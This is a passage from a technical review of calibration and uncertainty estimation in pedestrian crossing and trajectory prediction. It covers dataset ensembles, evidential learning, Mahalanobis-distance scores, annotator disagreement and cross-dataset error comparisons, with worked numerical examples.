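On JAAD-behaviour, every version improved in both respects. The single networks had AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.58 on this test set, so almost any additional training data could help, and the ensemble added a network trained on the larger version of the same dataset. On PIE, the AUC of all five pre-trained versions fell by 0.06 to 0.12. Averaging over the three test sets hides these opposite results.

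It also hides where temperature scaling went wrong. On JAAD-all, its ECE rose from 0.037 to 0.142, the highest of the six. On the other two test sets alone, it would have ranked third.

Last-layer variational inference has the more consistent result, with the lowest ensemble ECE on all three test sets (0.045 on PIE, 0.036 on JAAD-behaviour and 0.046 on JAAD-all). But its AUC on JAAD-all fell from 0.77 to 0.69, the largest drop of any version, and its MCE on PIE was the second worst. Some of the low ECE may come from cautious predictions that separate pedestrians less well. The method deserves another test, but the evidence for it so far is one comparison on two video collections.

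### How much of the test is unfamiliar

Each ensemble includes a network trained on the dataset the ensemble is tested on, but Gesnouin and colleagues describe the results as performance under dataset shift.

| Test set | PIE network | JAAD-behaviour network | JAAD-all network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | Trained on this dataset | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar |
| JAAD-behaviour | Unfamiliar | Trained on this dataset | Trained on the larger version |
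| JAAD-all | Unfamiliar | Trained on the smaller version | Trained on this dataset |

None of the three tests is a cross-dataset test, because at least one of the averaged networks was trained on the dataset being tested. On the two JAAD test sets, only the PIE network is tested on unfamiliar streets. The PIE test is harder because two of the three networks were not trained on PIE footage, but the third was trained on other pedestrians filmed in the same city with the same camera.

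If one network in an ensemble was trained on data from the test domain, it can hide the failure of the other two. Suppose both JAAD networks learned nothing that applies in Toronto and gave every PIE pedestrian a probability of 0.5. The ensemble's output would then be (p + 1)/3, where p is the output of the PIE network. This formula keeps the pedestrians in the same order, so the ensemble would have the same AUC as the PIE network alone.

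The probabilities would change, but they would still understate the problem. If the PIE network gave a pedestrian a 5% chance of crossing and each of the two JAAD networks gave 50%, the ensemble would give 35%. A developer using a JAAD-trained predictor in Toronto would have only the 50% estimate.

The comparison between the two columns of mean ECE has another weakness. The in-domain figures come from one network and the ensemble figures from three averaged networks, so the number of networks changes along with the training data. Averaging alone would alter the ECE, even without any unfamiliar data. A useful control would be a deep ensemble of three networks all trained on the target dataset. Both ensembles would then average the same number of networks, so any difference between them would come from the training data.

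Class weights also distort each network's probabilities, even in-domain, so part of the ensemble's ECE may not be due to domain shift.

### Why the average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

Averaging can also create calibration errors that none of the networks had. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) shows that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated if at least two of them have nonzero weight.

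For example, suppose each pedestrian shows exactly one of three cues, such as a turn of the head, a change of pace or a position at the kerb. The cue suggests crossing for half of the pedestrians, 90% of whom cross, and waiting for the other half, 10% of whom cross. Three networks have each learned a different cue. Each network predicts a crossing probability of 0.9 or 0.1 when its cue is present and 0.5 when it isn't.

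All three networks are perfectly calibrated. When a network outputs 0.9, 90% of pedestrians cross, and when it outputs 0.5, half do. But when a pedestrian shows a cue that points towards crossing, the networks output 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.63. The true probability of crossing is 0.9, because one network has recognised the cue and the other two have no information that contradicts it. For a cue that points towards waiting, the average is 0.37 and the true probability is 0.1. The ECE is zero for each network and 0.27 for the average.

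The average still predicts better than any single network. Its yes-or-no answers are right 90% of the time, compared with 63% for each network, although its probabilities understate that accuracy. Its Brier score is also better, at 0.161 instead of 0.197.

Wu and Gales (2021) explain the connection in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* An ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members, and in the example both are 0.63. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy, so an ensemble that is more accurate than its members are on average must be underconfident.

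Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, give a formula for the size of the effect when there are two classes. They define a score that compares the actual Brier score with the one the predictor would get if all its probabilities were right:

D = Brier − (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Apart from chance variation, D is zero for a calibrated predictor. It is positive for one that is generally overconfident and negative for one that is generally underconfident. Let V be the variance of the networks' outputs for the same pedestrian, averaged over all pedestrians. Their result for an equally weighted average then becomes

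D(ensemble) = average D of the networks − 2V

This happens because the only term in D that is not linear in p, once the squares are expanded, is 2p². Averaging the networks' predictions leaves the linear terms unchanged and reduces the squared term by twice the variance, V. If the networks are calibrated, their average D is zero, so any disagreement between them makes the ensemble's D negative, which means the ensemble can't be calibrated. In the example, V is 0.036 and the ensemble's D is −0.071.

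The formula also holds for networks that aren't calibrated, so it covers dataset ensembles on unfamiliar streets. If the networks are overconfident, with an average D of 0.05, a variance of 0.025 between their outputs brings the ensemble's D to zero. Their outputs would then typically lie about 0.16 from the average. A smaller variance leaves the ensemble overconfident, and a larger one makes it underconfident. However, a D of zero doesn't prove that a predictor is calibrated, because overconfidence in some cases can cancel underconfidence in others.

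Rahaman and Thiery observed the effect in real networks. On three image datasets, the average of 30 networks was consistently less confident than the individual networks. They also tested networks trained on blended pairs of images, a technique that tends to make networks underconfident. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, averaging 20 such networks with Monte Carlo dropout raised the ECE from 4.9 to 9.1 percentage points.

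This may explain part of the 2022 results, though it remains a guess without signed errors or reliability diagrams for the ensembles. On JAAD-behaviour, single networks had an ECE around 0.15 in most versions and could barely tell crossers from non-crossers, so they were probably overconfident, and averaging helped. On JAAD-all, temperature scaling had already corrected the familiar network. That left little overconfidence for averaging to offset, and the ECE rose.

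Disagreement has a simpler effect on the Brier score. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) points out that an ensemble's Brier score is always at least as good as the average of its members' scores. The improvement equals V. Beating that average on a new dataset therefore shows only that the members of a dataset ensemble disagree. A better comparison is with the best single member, or with one network trained on all the data.

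### Correcting the average

The simplest correction is to average and then fit a temperature. In the example with three cues, a temperature of 0.25 turns 0.63 back into 0.90 and 0.37 into 0.10. Rahaman and Thiery recommend this order and found that it could halve the ECE of ordinary deep ensembles when training data were scarce.

Their tests used in-domain data. Roschewitz and colleagues compared both orders on their eight image tasks with real shifts, using random combinations of three networks. Fitting the temperature after averaging gave better calibration on familiar data for most tasks, but fitting one for each network before averaging was better on shifted data. This is probably because networks become overconfident on unfamiliar images, and the underconfidence that averaging introduces helps offset this. Fitting a temperature afterwards on familiar images removes that underconfidence.

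The same reasoning may explain why unrelated texture images in the validation data, which helped single networks under shift, often made ensembles worse. Averaging had already reduced confidence, and the extra images probably reduced it too far.

Gesnouin and colleagues don't say whether they applied temperature scaling before or after averaging, but their description suggests that they scaled each network on its own dataset first. Roschewitz and colleagues' results favour this order for unfamiliar data. But the JAAD-all test data was mostly familiar, and on familiar data this order tends to leave an ensemble underconfident.

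Ranjan and Gneiting propose a more flexible correction, which passes the weighted average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. If both equal 1, the average doesn't change. If they are equal and larger than 1, probabilities move away from 0.5. Unequal values can also correct for a different share of pedestrians who cross. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, developers can fit α, β and the weights together by maximum likelihood.

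Fitting the weights requires labelled cases, which may not exist for a new city. If the developer fits them on PIE's validation data, most of the weight will probably go to the PIE network, because it was trained on data from the same city, Toronto. Those weights would give no indication of how to weight the networks for an Indian city. Equal weights are a sensible default until labels from the new city are available.

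No fixed formula works for every group of networks, because the correct combination depends on how much the cues they have learned overlap. In the example, each network has learned a different cue, and adding their raw scores gives the right answer, since 2.2 + 0 + 0 corresponds to 0.90. If all three had learned the same cue, each would output 0.9 and the plain average would be correct. Adding the scores would then count the same evidence three times and give 0.999. The overlap may also change from one city to another, which is a further reason to check a correction on data from outside the training domains.

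### Deep ensembles on shifted images

The methods in the 2022 study closely match those in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), a comparison on images, text and advertising data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained image classifiers on normal photographs and tested them on distorted ones, using 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of intensity.

With mild distortion, the methods had similarly low ECEs. As the distortion increased, the ECE of temperature scaling rose considerably, and deep ensembles of ten networks were the best calibrated. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Ovadia and colleagues also tried single networks with twice as many filters, to see whether the ensembles did better just because they were larger. The wider networks were no better than the original ones under medium or strong distortion.

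Temperature scaling therefore lost its advantage in both studies, but in different circumstances. In the image study, every network in the ensemble was trained on clean photographs and tested on distorted ones, whereas in the pedestrian study, at least one network in each ensemble had been trained on data like the test data. Ovadia and colleagues didn't train the networks within an ensemble on different datasets, so their strong result for deep ensembles provides little evidence about dataset ensembles.

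They also tested variational inference. On rotated and shifted images of handwritten digits, a version applied to the whole network was the least accurate on normal images but did best by a clear margin under strong distortion. Across the whole study, however, variational inference came last, according to Seligmann and colleagues' summary. This is a reason for caution about its win on pedestrian data.

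Artificial distortions may not resemble real changes of place or equipment. Seligmann and colleagues instead tested real shifts, including in wildlife photographs and satellite images, and found that ensembles generally improved both accuracy and calibration by a significant margin. The exception was fine-tuning large language models (further training of models that had already learned from a large body of text). Variational inference in the last layer was among the most accurate methods there, but a different method had the best calibration. I3D with sports-video weights is also fine-tuned, but it is a much smaller network and processes video.

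On their eight tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their individual members, whichever correction they used. The best results came from ensembles of networks fine-tuned from large pre-trained models. Gesnouin and colleagues also found that pre-training helped in-domain, which suggests that a crossing predictor could benefit from both pre-training and ensembling.

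Abe and colleagues question whether the benefit is specific to ensembles. They compared deep ensembles with a wide range of single networks on two image collections and found that performance on normal images largely predicted performance on shifted ones, with the same relationship for ensembles and single networks. If so, a larger single network that matches an ensemble on normal images should do about as well under shift. This seems to conflict with Ovadia and colleagues' results for wider networks, but those networks had only twice as many filters and may not have matched the ensembles on normal images.

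Abe and colleagues also examined whether disagreement can serve as a warning sign. Members of a deep ensemble disagreed more on shifted images, but only because each network was less certain there. Among images with the same average uncertainty, the members disagreed about as much on shifted images as on unshifted ones. A deep ensemble may therefore fail to flag an unfamiliar street if its individual networks are all confident there. Networks trained on data from different cities might be more useful for this, but Abe and colleagues did not test any.

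### Leaving the target out of every network

A cleaner version of the 2022 test would keep the target dataset out of every network's training data. This would require a third dataset besides JAAD and PIE, because the two versions of JAAD come from the same videos and so count as one dataset.

A tester would use PIE (filmed in Toronto), JAAD and IDD-PeD (filmed in India), predicting crossings in each by averaging networks trained on the other two, with JAAD-all as the training version of JAAD. The tester would first have to match the datasets' frame rates. PSI is less suitable because its labels are annotators' judgements.

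*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a study of calibration under covariate shift, uses a similar design with a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. It takes each style in turn as the target and merges the other three for training. A pedestrian study could train one network on the merged datasets and also average networks trained separately on each dataset, to test whether averaging works better than pooling the footage.

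Temperatures and ensemble weights would have to be fitted on validation data from the training datasets. The tester should first undo the class weights and then report the signed ECE on crossing probability for each network and for the ensemble. If the individual networks are overconfident on the target and the ensemble is not, averaging probably helped. If the networks are well calibrated and the ensemble is underconfident, averaging caused the underconfidence.

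A deep ensemble with the same number of networks, trained on the target dataset, would show how much averaging changes calibration without any shift. Even with that comparison, the study would have only three target datasets, and a method that did best on all three could still fail in a fourth city.

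## Predictors that estimate their own uncertainty, and human disagreement as a yardstick

Comparing the outputs of several networks takes several times the computation of running one, and the members of a deep ensemble can all make confident predictions on an unfamiliar street. Some crossing predictors instead use a single network that outputs both a crossing probability and an uncertainty score. Developers usually check whether the score is higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, and sometimes whether it is higher for pedestrians that human observers disagree about. A score can pass both checks even if the crossing probabilities are badly calibrated.

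### Evidence for and against crossing

Evidential learning trains a network to distinguish an ambiguous pedestrian from an unfamiliar one, which a single crossing probability cannot do. *TrEP* (Zhang, Tian and Ding, 2023) applied evidential learning to crossing prediction.

For each pedestrian, their network outputs two numbers that cannot be negative, the evidence for crossing (e₁) and the evidence for not crossing (e₀). Adding 1 to each gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which here is a curve showing how plausible each crossing probability from 0 to 1 is. If S = e₁ + e₀ + 2, the average of the curve (used as the crossing probability) and the uncertainty u are

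p = (e₁ + 1) / S

u = 2 / S

The variance of the curve is p(1 − p)/(S + 1), so more evidence makes the curve narrower.

| Evidence for crossing | Evidence for not crossing | Crossing probability | u | Standard deviation of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 18 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The top row would suit an unfamiliar pedestrian, and the middle row a familiar kind of pedestrian who crosses half the time.

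Whether a trained network makes this distinction depends on its training objective, which is mainly the squared error of the average probability plus the variance of the curve. For any given average, more evidence lowers the variance, and so lowers this part of the objective, in common and rare cases alike. Only a penalty for departing from the flat, no-evidence curve limits the evidence. So u depends on the strength of that penalty and is not a count of similar pedestrians in the training data.

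Zhang and colleagues give this penalty a weight of 10. If they had used the formula exactly as printed, the penalty would have outweighed everything else, and even a pedestrian certain to cross would have a u of about 0.97. Their examples include u values as low as 0.10, so their code probably penalises only evidence for the wrong outcome, which fits their description in words. This penalty discourages evidence when similar pedestrians sometimes cross and sometimes don't, because evidence for either outcome is wrong for some of them. An ambiguous pedestrian would then get a high u, just like an unfamiliar one.

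### What the TrEP experiments found

TrEP uses the position and shape of the pedestrian's bounding box and, on PIE and JAAD, the car's speed or the driver's action, but no images. It processes these inputs with a transformer, a type of network that relates each frame to all the others. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested it separately on each dataset, so these are in-domain tests. They then rejected every prediction with a u above 0.6.

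| Dataset | Accuracy, all cases | Share of cases kept | Accuracy, kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 0.92 | 96% | 0.93 |
| JAAD | 0.88 | 89% | 0.91 |
| PSI | 0.82 | 75% | 0.85 |

Before rejection, the evidential network was about as accurate as a softmax version of the same design, so estimating u barely affected accuracy. Rejection raised accuracy by one to three percentage points but left AUC unchanged, at 0.94 on PIE and 0.86 on JAAD.

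On PSI, the figures imply that about 73% of the rejected predictions were right. These predictions had a u above 0.6, which limits the network's confidence to below 0.70, so the network was probably underconfident about them. Zhang and colleagues report no ECE, Brier score or log loss, so readers have to rely on indirect checks like this one.

They do publish six examples from PIE, and in every one the confidence equals 1 − u/2 after rounding. This happens when all the evidence is for one outcome, as in the bottom row of the table of evidence. In such cases u adds no information beyond the confidence, and rejecting predictions with u above 0.6 is the same as rejecting those with confidence below 0.70, which doesn't require evidential learning. Six selected examples can't show that this holds for the whole test set, but a comparison with a simple confidence threshold could have shown whether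 it does.

Two of the examples are errors on unusual behaviour. A group walks in front of the car to board a bus, which PIE labels as "not crossing", but TrEP gave two people in the group crossing probabilities of 0.76 and 0.80. Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to a lack of similar cases in the training data. Uncertainty should be high in such cases, but u was only 0.48 and 0.39, so the threshold of 0.6 would have kept both wrong predictions.

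In another example, a child crossing with an adult had a u of 1. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few children. They also note that the pedestrians and the driver were negotiating who would go first, so the high u could equally reflect an ambiguous scene.

*ESIA* (Wu, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve models from 2020 to 2026 and reports only classification measures. The last step of the paper's own model chooses the most consistent set of yes-or-no answers for everyone in the scene and produces no probability for a planner to use.

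### Distance from the training data

The PSI model of Ashayer and colleagues has two uncertainty scores, which it computes from the network's internal features instead of its final output.

For the variational score, part of the network turns each case into a normal distribution with a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² in every dimension j. The score is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far this distribution is from a standard normal one:

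KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

This is zero if every mean is 0 and every variance is 1. Ashayer and colleagues interpret a high value as epistemic uncertainty. But the standard normal distribution is a fixed reference, so the value could be high for a common kind of pedestrian and low for an unfamiliar kind.

The Mahalanobis distance makes a direct comparison with the training data. If v is the list of features for a case, m their average in the training data and Σ their covariance matrix (which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together), then

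D² = (v − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − m)

Suppose a pedestrian is 5 units from the average on each of two uncorrelated features whose standard deviations are 1 and 5. The first feature adds 25 to D² and the second adds only 1, because a difference of 5 is normal for that feature. An unusual combination of correlated features also increases the distance, even if each value is ordinary.

A class-conditional version, which compares a case with the training data for each class instead of the overall average, gives the best results. A pedestrian halfway between typical crossers and typical non-crossers can be far from both, so a large distance may indicate ambiguity as well as unfamiliarity.

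To test the scores, Ashayer and colleagues measured an error-detection AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.77 on PSI 1.0 and 0.66 on the larger PSI 2.0. The variational score reached 0.59 and 0.53, not much better than chance. Scores based on ordinary confidence came close to the Mahalanobis distance but did worse.

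They also tried selective prediction, in which the model withholds its prediction on the cases with the largest distances. The last column of the table is calculated from the other columns.

| Dataset | All cases | 90% kept | 80% kept | Accuracy on the withheld 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI 1.0 | 0.888 | 0.914 | 0.935 | 0.70 |
| PSI 2.0 | 0.708 | 0.731 | 0.752 | 0.53 |

Keeping 80% of the cases raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on PSI 1.0 and 4.4 on PSI 2.0. The paper's abstract gives a gain of up to 0.4 points, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

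The improvement on PSI 2.0 is modest. Of every 100 predictions, 29 were wrong. Withholding the 20 most distant cases removed about nine of these errors, compared with about six if 20 had been withheld at random. The paper's main results give an accuracy of 0.73 on PSI 2.0 with no predictions withheld, perhaps because they use a different decision threshold. If so, a better threshold alone might have achieved half of the gain.

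A bigger concern is that some of the model's inputs come from text descriptions, apparently the explanations PSI's annotators wrote for their own judgements. Since those judgements also supply the labels, the text may reveal what the model is supposed to predict. The model's AUC on PSI 1.0 fell from 0.94 to 0.79 without the situational inputs, which include the text in numerical form and traffic information.

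Missing text may also affect the distance score. Ashayer and colleagues show a high-risk case with a score of 2,330 and a low-risk case with a score of 11. The high-risk scene had no written explanation, and neither would any scene a vehicle encounters on the road.

All of these tests are in-domain. With a different camera, nearly every pedestrian might be far from the training data, so a model set to withhold 20% of its predictions in Indianapolis might withhold almost all of them elsewhere. That would be a useful warning, but it would not show how often people cross there.

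Even in-domain, a predictor can rank its errors well without being calibrated. If a developer replaced every crossing probability above 0.5 with 0.99 and every one below 0.5 with 0.01, the probabilities would be far too extreme. With a decision threshold of 0.5, though, the yes-or-no answers, the distances, the error-detection AUC and the selective accuracy would all stay the same.

### A calibration table with an impossible ECE

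Ashayer and colleagues are among the few who report calibration for a crossing predictor. They measured it before and after temperature scaling.

| Dataset | Temperature scaling | Brier score | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI 1.0 | Before | 0.093 | 0.360 | 0.320 |
| PSI 1.0 | After | 0.093 | 0.367 | 0.333 |
| PSI 2.0 | Before | 0.214 | 0.311 | 0.753 |
| PSI 2.0 | After | 0.188 | 0.189 | 0.562 |

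They describe the ECE as based on the crossing probability. When they use confidence instead, the ECE is 0.050 on PSI 1.0 and 0.037 on PSI 2.0, and they attribute part of the difference to class imbalance.

The Brier score can't be smaller than the square of the ECE, whatever the class balance, but for PSI 1.0 it is. So the 0.360 can't be the usual ECE on crossing probability. This conclusion and the reconstruction below are this report's inferences, not published findings.

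The most likely mistake is comparing the average crossing probability in each bin with the accuracy instead of the share of crossers. The published precision and recall imply that the model predicted "not crossing" in about 48% of PSI 1.0 cases and was right in 80.5% of them. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore have an average crossing probability of 0.195 in this group, and the mistaken comparison would give a gap of 0.805 − 0.195 = 0.61. Weighted by the group's 48% share of cases, this gap would add 0.29 to the ECE.

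Adding the confidence-based ECE of 0.05, as a rough allowance for real miscalibration, gives 0.34, compared with the published 0.360 ± 0.033. The same calculation for PSI 2.0 gives 0.18, compared with a published value of 0.189 ± 0.031 after temperature scaling. The mistake would therefore explain both published values.

The low confidence-based ECE doesn't prove good calibration either. On PSI 1.0, "crossing" predictions were right 95.5% of the time and "not crossing" predictions 80.5%. If the average confidence were 0.88 in both groups, underconfidence in the first and overconfidence in the second could cancel out in the ECE, even though the predicted crossing probability would be about 0.075 too low on average in both. Pedestrians predicted not to cross would then have an average predicted crossing probability of 0.12, but 19.5% of them would be labelled "crossing".

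The log loss on PSI 2.0 is more informative. About 59% of the test cases are crossings, so a model that gave every pedestrian a 0.59 probability of crossing would have a log loss of 0.68. The uncorrected model did worse, at 0.753, even though its AUC was 0.79. It ranked pedestrians fairly well but was far too confident, and temperature scaling fixed much of the problem. The temperature came from PSI validation data, so the result doesn't show whether the correction would work on other datasets.

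### How observers judged intention

The labels in PSI are human judgements, and PIE has similar judgements as well as a record of who crossed. Rasouli and colleagues showed observers a clip of about three seconds for each pedestrian and asked whether the person wanted to cross the street. The observers answered on a five-point scale from definite yes to definite no. Five people watched all 1,842 clips in a laboratory, and more than 700 people in Canada and the United States gave ten more answers per clip online.

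For the first version of PSI, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2021) had 24 drivers judge all 110 encounters, which took place away from intersections. In the current version by Jing and colleagues, 74 drivers split the judging of 196 encounters.

| | PIE | PSI, first version | PSI, current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements per case | 15 | 24 | 9 to 24 |
| Timing | Once per clip | Every frame | Every frame |
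| Scenes with average disagreement below 20% | Not reported | Over 95% | Over 58% |
| Cases where disagreement peaks above 50% | Not reported | Over 70% | Over 30% |

Disagreement in PSI is the share of drivers who did not choose the most popular answer. With only two answers it could not exceed 50%, so the peaks above 50% are moments when drivers were divided among "Cross", "Not Cross" and "Not Sure". The drivers also changed their answers at different moments, which creates temporary disagreement even if they all settle on the same answer. A planner especially needs a good probability estimate at such moments, because the pedestrian may be about to step out.

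Rasouli and colleagues report very high agreement between raters for PIE, with an intraclass correlation of 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 online, where 1 is perfect consistency. But these values describe the average of five or ten ratings, which removes much of the individual variation. The standard conversion to a single rater gives about 0.87 in the laboratory and 0.57 online, so one online observer's answer is a much less reliable label than the average.

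An average rating also doesn't show how observers disagreed. An average of exactly 3, "not sure", could mean that everyone was unsure or that half were certain of each answer, though only ten pedestrians in York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* had this average. The dataset also provides an intention probability for each pedestrian, aggregated from the responses, but this is neither the share of observers who said yes nor the frequency of crossing.

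### Does model uncertainty follow human disagreement?

Zhang and colleagues compared TrEP's u with the disagreement among observers, which they scored from 0 when everyone agreed to 1 when observers were evenly split. The correlation was 0.60 on PSI but −0.17 on PIE. They suggest that PSI's frame-by-frame labels let the model learn patterns similar to those people use, whereas PIE has one fixed label per pedestrian.

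The training labels may explain the difference more simply. On PIE, TrEP learned to predict whether people crossed, but the observers judged whether people wanted to cross. Observers may agree that someone waiting at a kerb for a gap in traffic wants to cross, even when it is uncertain whether that person will step out in front of this car. On PSI, the training labels and the disagreement come from the same judgements. A low correlation on PIE therefore does not necessarily indicate a fault in the model.

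Training on majority votes doesn't teach a model to reproduce the spread of opinion. Jing and colleagues use the majority answer as the label and weight each case by one minus its disagreement. If 70% of drivers say "cross" for some recognisable kind of scene, the target is still 1, so a network that fits the objective exactly outputs 1, rather than the 0.7 it would output if the target were 0.7.

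The weights can also distort how often the majority says "cross". Suppose a network can't distinguish two kinds of scene. In 60% of the cases the majority says "cross", with 10% disagreement, and in the other 40% it says "not cross", with 40% disagreement. The weights are 0.9 and 0.6, so the best output is

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.69

instead of 0.60. In the experiments of Jing and colleagues, weighting raised the accuracy of four models by about 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, but they did not measure its effect on calibration.

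### Matching opinion or matching behaviour

A model could be calibrated to the share of drivers who would say that a pedestrian intends to cross, or to the share of such pedestrians who do cross. A tester can check the first against answers from held-out annotators and the second against recorded crossings.

The case for testing predictors against behaviour is that a collision depends on what the pedestrian does. Observers can agree almost unanimously and still estimate the crossing rate poorly. In PIE, only 36% of the pedestrians judged to want to cross did so in front of the car. Disagreement also depends on who the observers are. All of PSI's annotators have US driving licences, and Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' judgements may not generalise to other cultures. A model that reproduced those judgements perfectly could still be miscalibrated in an Indian city.

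One argument for using annotators' opinions is that a recorded outcome depends on how the driver behaved. Some of the 898 PIE pedestrians who wanted to cross but didn't may have stayed on the kerb because the car kept going. If an automated vehicle slowed down for them, more would cross, so the recorded crossing frequency would be too low for that vehicle. The wish to cross probably depends less on the car's behaviour. Opinions also give a graded label for each pedestrian, whereas an outcome is yes or no. But the share of annotators who think a pedestrian wants to cross is imprecise when there are few annotators, with a standard error of up to 17 percentage points for nine people and 10 for 24.

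For a planner, behaviour is the better final target, but judgements of intention can help to predict it. Rasouli and colleagues found only two pedestrians who crossed although observers had not judged that they wanted to, compared with 430 who neither wanted to cross nor did. The judgements were therefore very good at identifying people who would stay out of the road. A developer could combine a predicted probability of intention with the crossing rate for each group. On PIE, a pedestrian with an 80% chance of wanting to cross would have a crossing probability of

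0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.29

The 36% reflects human drivers in Toronto. In another city, or with a vehicle that yields more often, the developer would have to measure the rate again. If 70% of the people who wanted to cross did so, the same pedestrian would have a crossing probability of 0.56.

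## Evidence from trajectory prediction

TrEP and the PSI model of Ashayer and colleagues were tested only on in-domain data, so nobody knows whether their uncertainty scores would work in an unfamiliar city. Researchers have come closer to answering this for trajectory predictors, which forecast a road user's path over the next few seconds. Trajectory datasets are also much larger and more varied. The Shifts dataset of 2021 contains 600,000 scenes from six locations, while PIE has 1,842 pedestrians from one city.

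A path forecast for a pedestrian implies a crossing forecast. If a predictor gives three possible paths, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second enters the road, the implied crossing probability is 0.3. If path probabilities become unreliable in a new city, the crossing probabilities derived from them probably will too.

The comparison is limited because most of these studies concern vehicles, which usually follow lanes. Trajectory predictors also usually use positions on a map instead of raw camera images, so a different lens affects them only through errors in the measured positions. Testers also measure error in metres, which can make pedestrian forecasts look better than they are. In *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) found small errors for pedestrians and attributed them to low speed.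 But a forecast that is wrong by half a metre can place a person on the kerb when they are actually in the road.

### Coverage, path probabilities and retention curves

Many trajectory predictors give a region around each predicted position. Coverage is the share of cases in which the actual position falls inside the region. A 90% region should therefore have a coverage of 90%. Suppose the actual errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each direction, but the predictor assumes a standard deviation of s. The coverage of its 90% region is then

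1 − 0.1^((s/σ)²)

If the predicted spread is half the true spread, the region contains the person only 44% of the time. A tester should also report the size of the regions, because a region that covers the whole street has perfect coverage but doesn't help locate the person.

Other predictors output several paths with a probability for each. Testers can count the path closest to the real one as correct and compute an ECE from the path probabilities. But a low ECE doesn't mean that any of the paths was close. If all six predicted paths keep a pedestrian on the pavement and she steps into the road, one of them still counts as correct, whereas measuring coverage would show that none was close.

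An error-retention curve tests how well an uncertainty score picks out bad predictions. One at a time, from most to least uncertain, the tester replaces each prediction with the true path, which has zero error. After each replacement, the tester computes the average error over all cases. Suppose five predictions, ordered from most to least uncertain, have errors of 1.2, 2.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 metres.

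| Predictions replaced | Average error, by uncertainty | Best possible order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The area under the curve (R-AUC) is 0.34 here, compared with 0.28 for the best order and 0.50 for a random one, and lower is better. R-AUC also falls if all the errors shrink and the ranking stays the same, so it helps to compare it with the random value, which is half the average error.

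Multiplying every uncertainty by ten would not change the curve, so R-AUC measures ranking, not calibration, although several of the papers below call it "calibration".

### Three properties that papers often merge

Saying that uncertainty estimates "work" under domain shift can mean that uncertainty rises on unfamiliar data, that within that data it is higher for predictions with larger errors, or that predicted probabilities still match observed frequencies (calibration). A predictor can have the first two properties without being calibrated.

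Suppose a predictor is perfectly calibrated in its training city, where each pedestrian's position has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres around the prediction. In a new city, the true standard deviation is 0.5 metres for half of the pedestrians and 1.0 metres for the other half, and the predictor estimates 0.3 and 0.6. Its average estimate has risen from 0.30 to 0.45 metres, and it correctly ranks the second group as less predictable. But both estimates are only 60% of the true values, so its 90% regions contain just 56% of the pedestrians.

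### Errors on an unfamiliar dataset

Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, measured how much accuracy falls when a model trained on one of two large datasets, Waymo Open Motion and Argoverse 2, is tested on the other. They put both datasets into the same format, with 5 seconds of history and 4.1 seconds to predict. They did not report results for vehicles and pedestrians separately. The table shows the average error of their own model, EP-Q, when it predicts a single path. The cross-dataset values are the in-domain errors plus the published changes.

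| Training data | Error on Waymo | Error on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.82 m | 1.46 m |
| Argoverse 2 | 1.14 m | 1.16 m |

When Yao and colleagues compare the values within each row, the Waymo-trained model gets 78% worse on unfamiliar data and the Argoverse-trained model gets 2% better. They find it surprising that the Waymo-trained model generalises worse despite having more training data.

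But Argoverse 2 is harder to predict, even for a model trained on it. Comparing values within each column keeps the test data the same, as Gesnouin and colleagues did for crossing prediction. In that comparison, training on the other dataset raises the error by 39% on Waymo and 26% on Argoverse 2, so models transfer poorly in both directions.

The same confusion can affect uncertainty estimates, which Yao and colleagues did not measure. A predictor's uncertainty may be higher on a new dataset because the traffic is unfamiliar or because it is inherently hard to predict.

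### Where uncertainty rises

Shao and colleagues tested deep ensembles at six intersections, one in Tianjin, one in Bulgaria and four in the United States. They trained an ensemble of five networks on the data from each intersection and tested every ensemble on all six, predicting the trajectories of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists 3 seconds ahead. On the Tianjin test data, single networks trained elsewhere had errors 95% to 265% higher than a single network trained there.

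The uncertainty score is the entropy of a normal distribution fitted to the positions that the five networks predict, averaged over the prediction period. If the positions have standard deviations σx and σy in the two directions, the entropy at one moment is

H = 1 + ln 2π + ln(σx σy)

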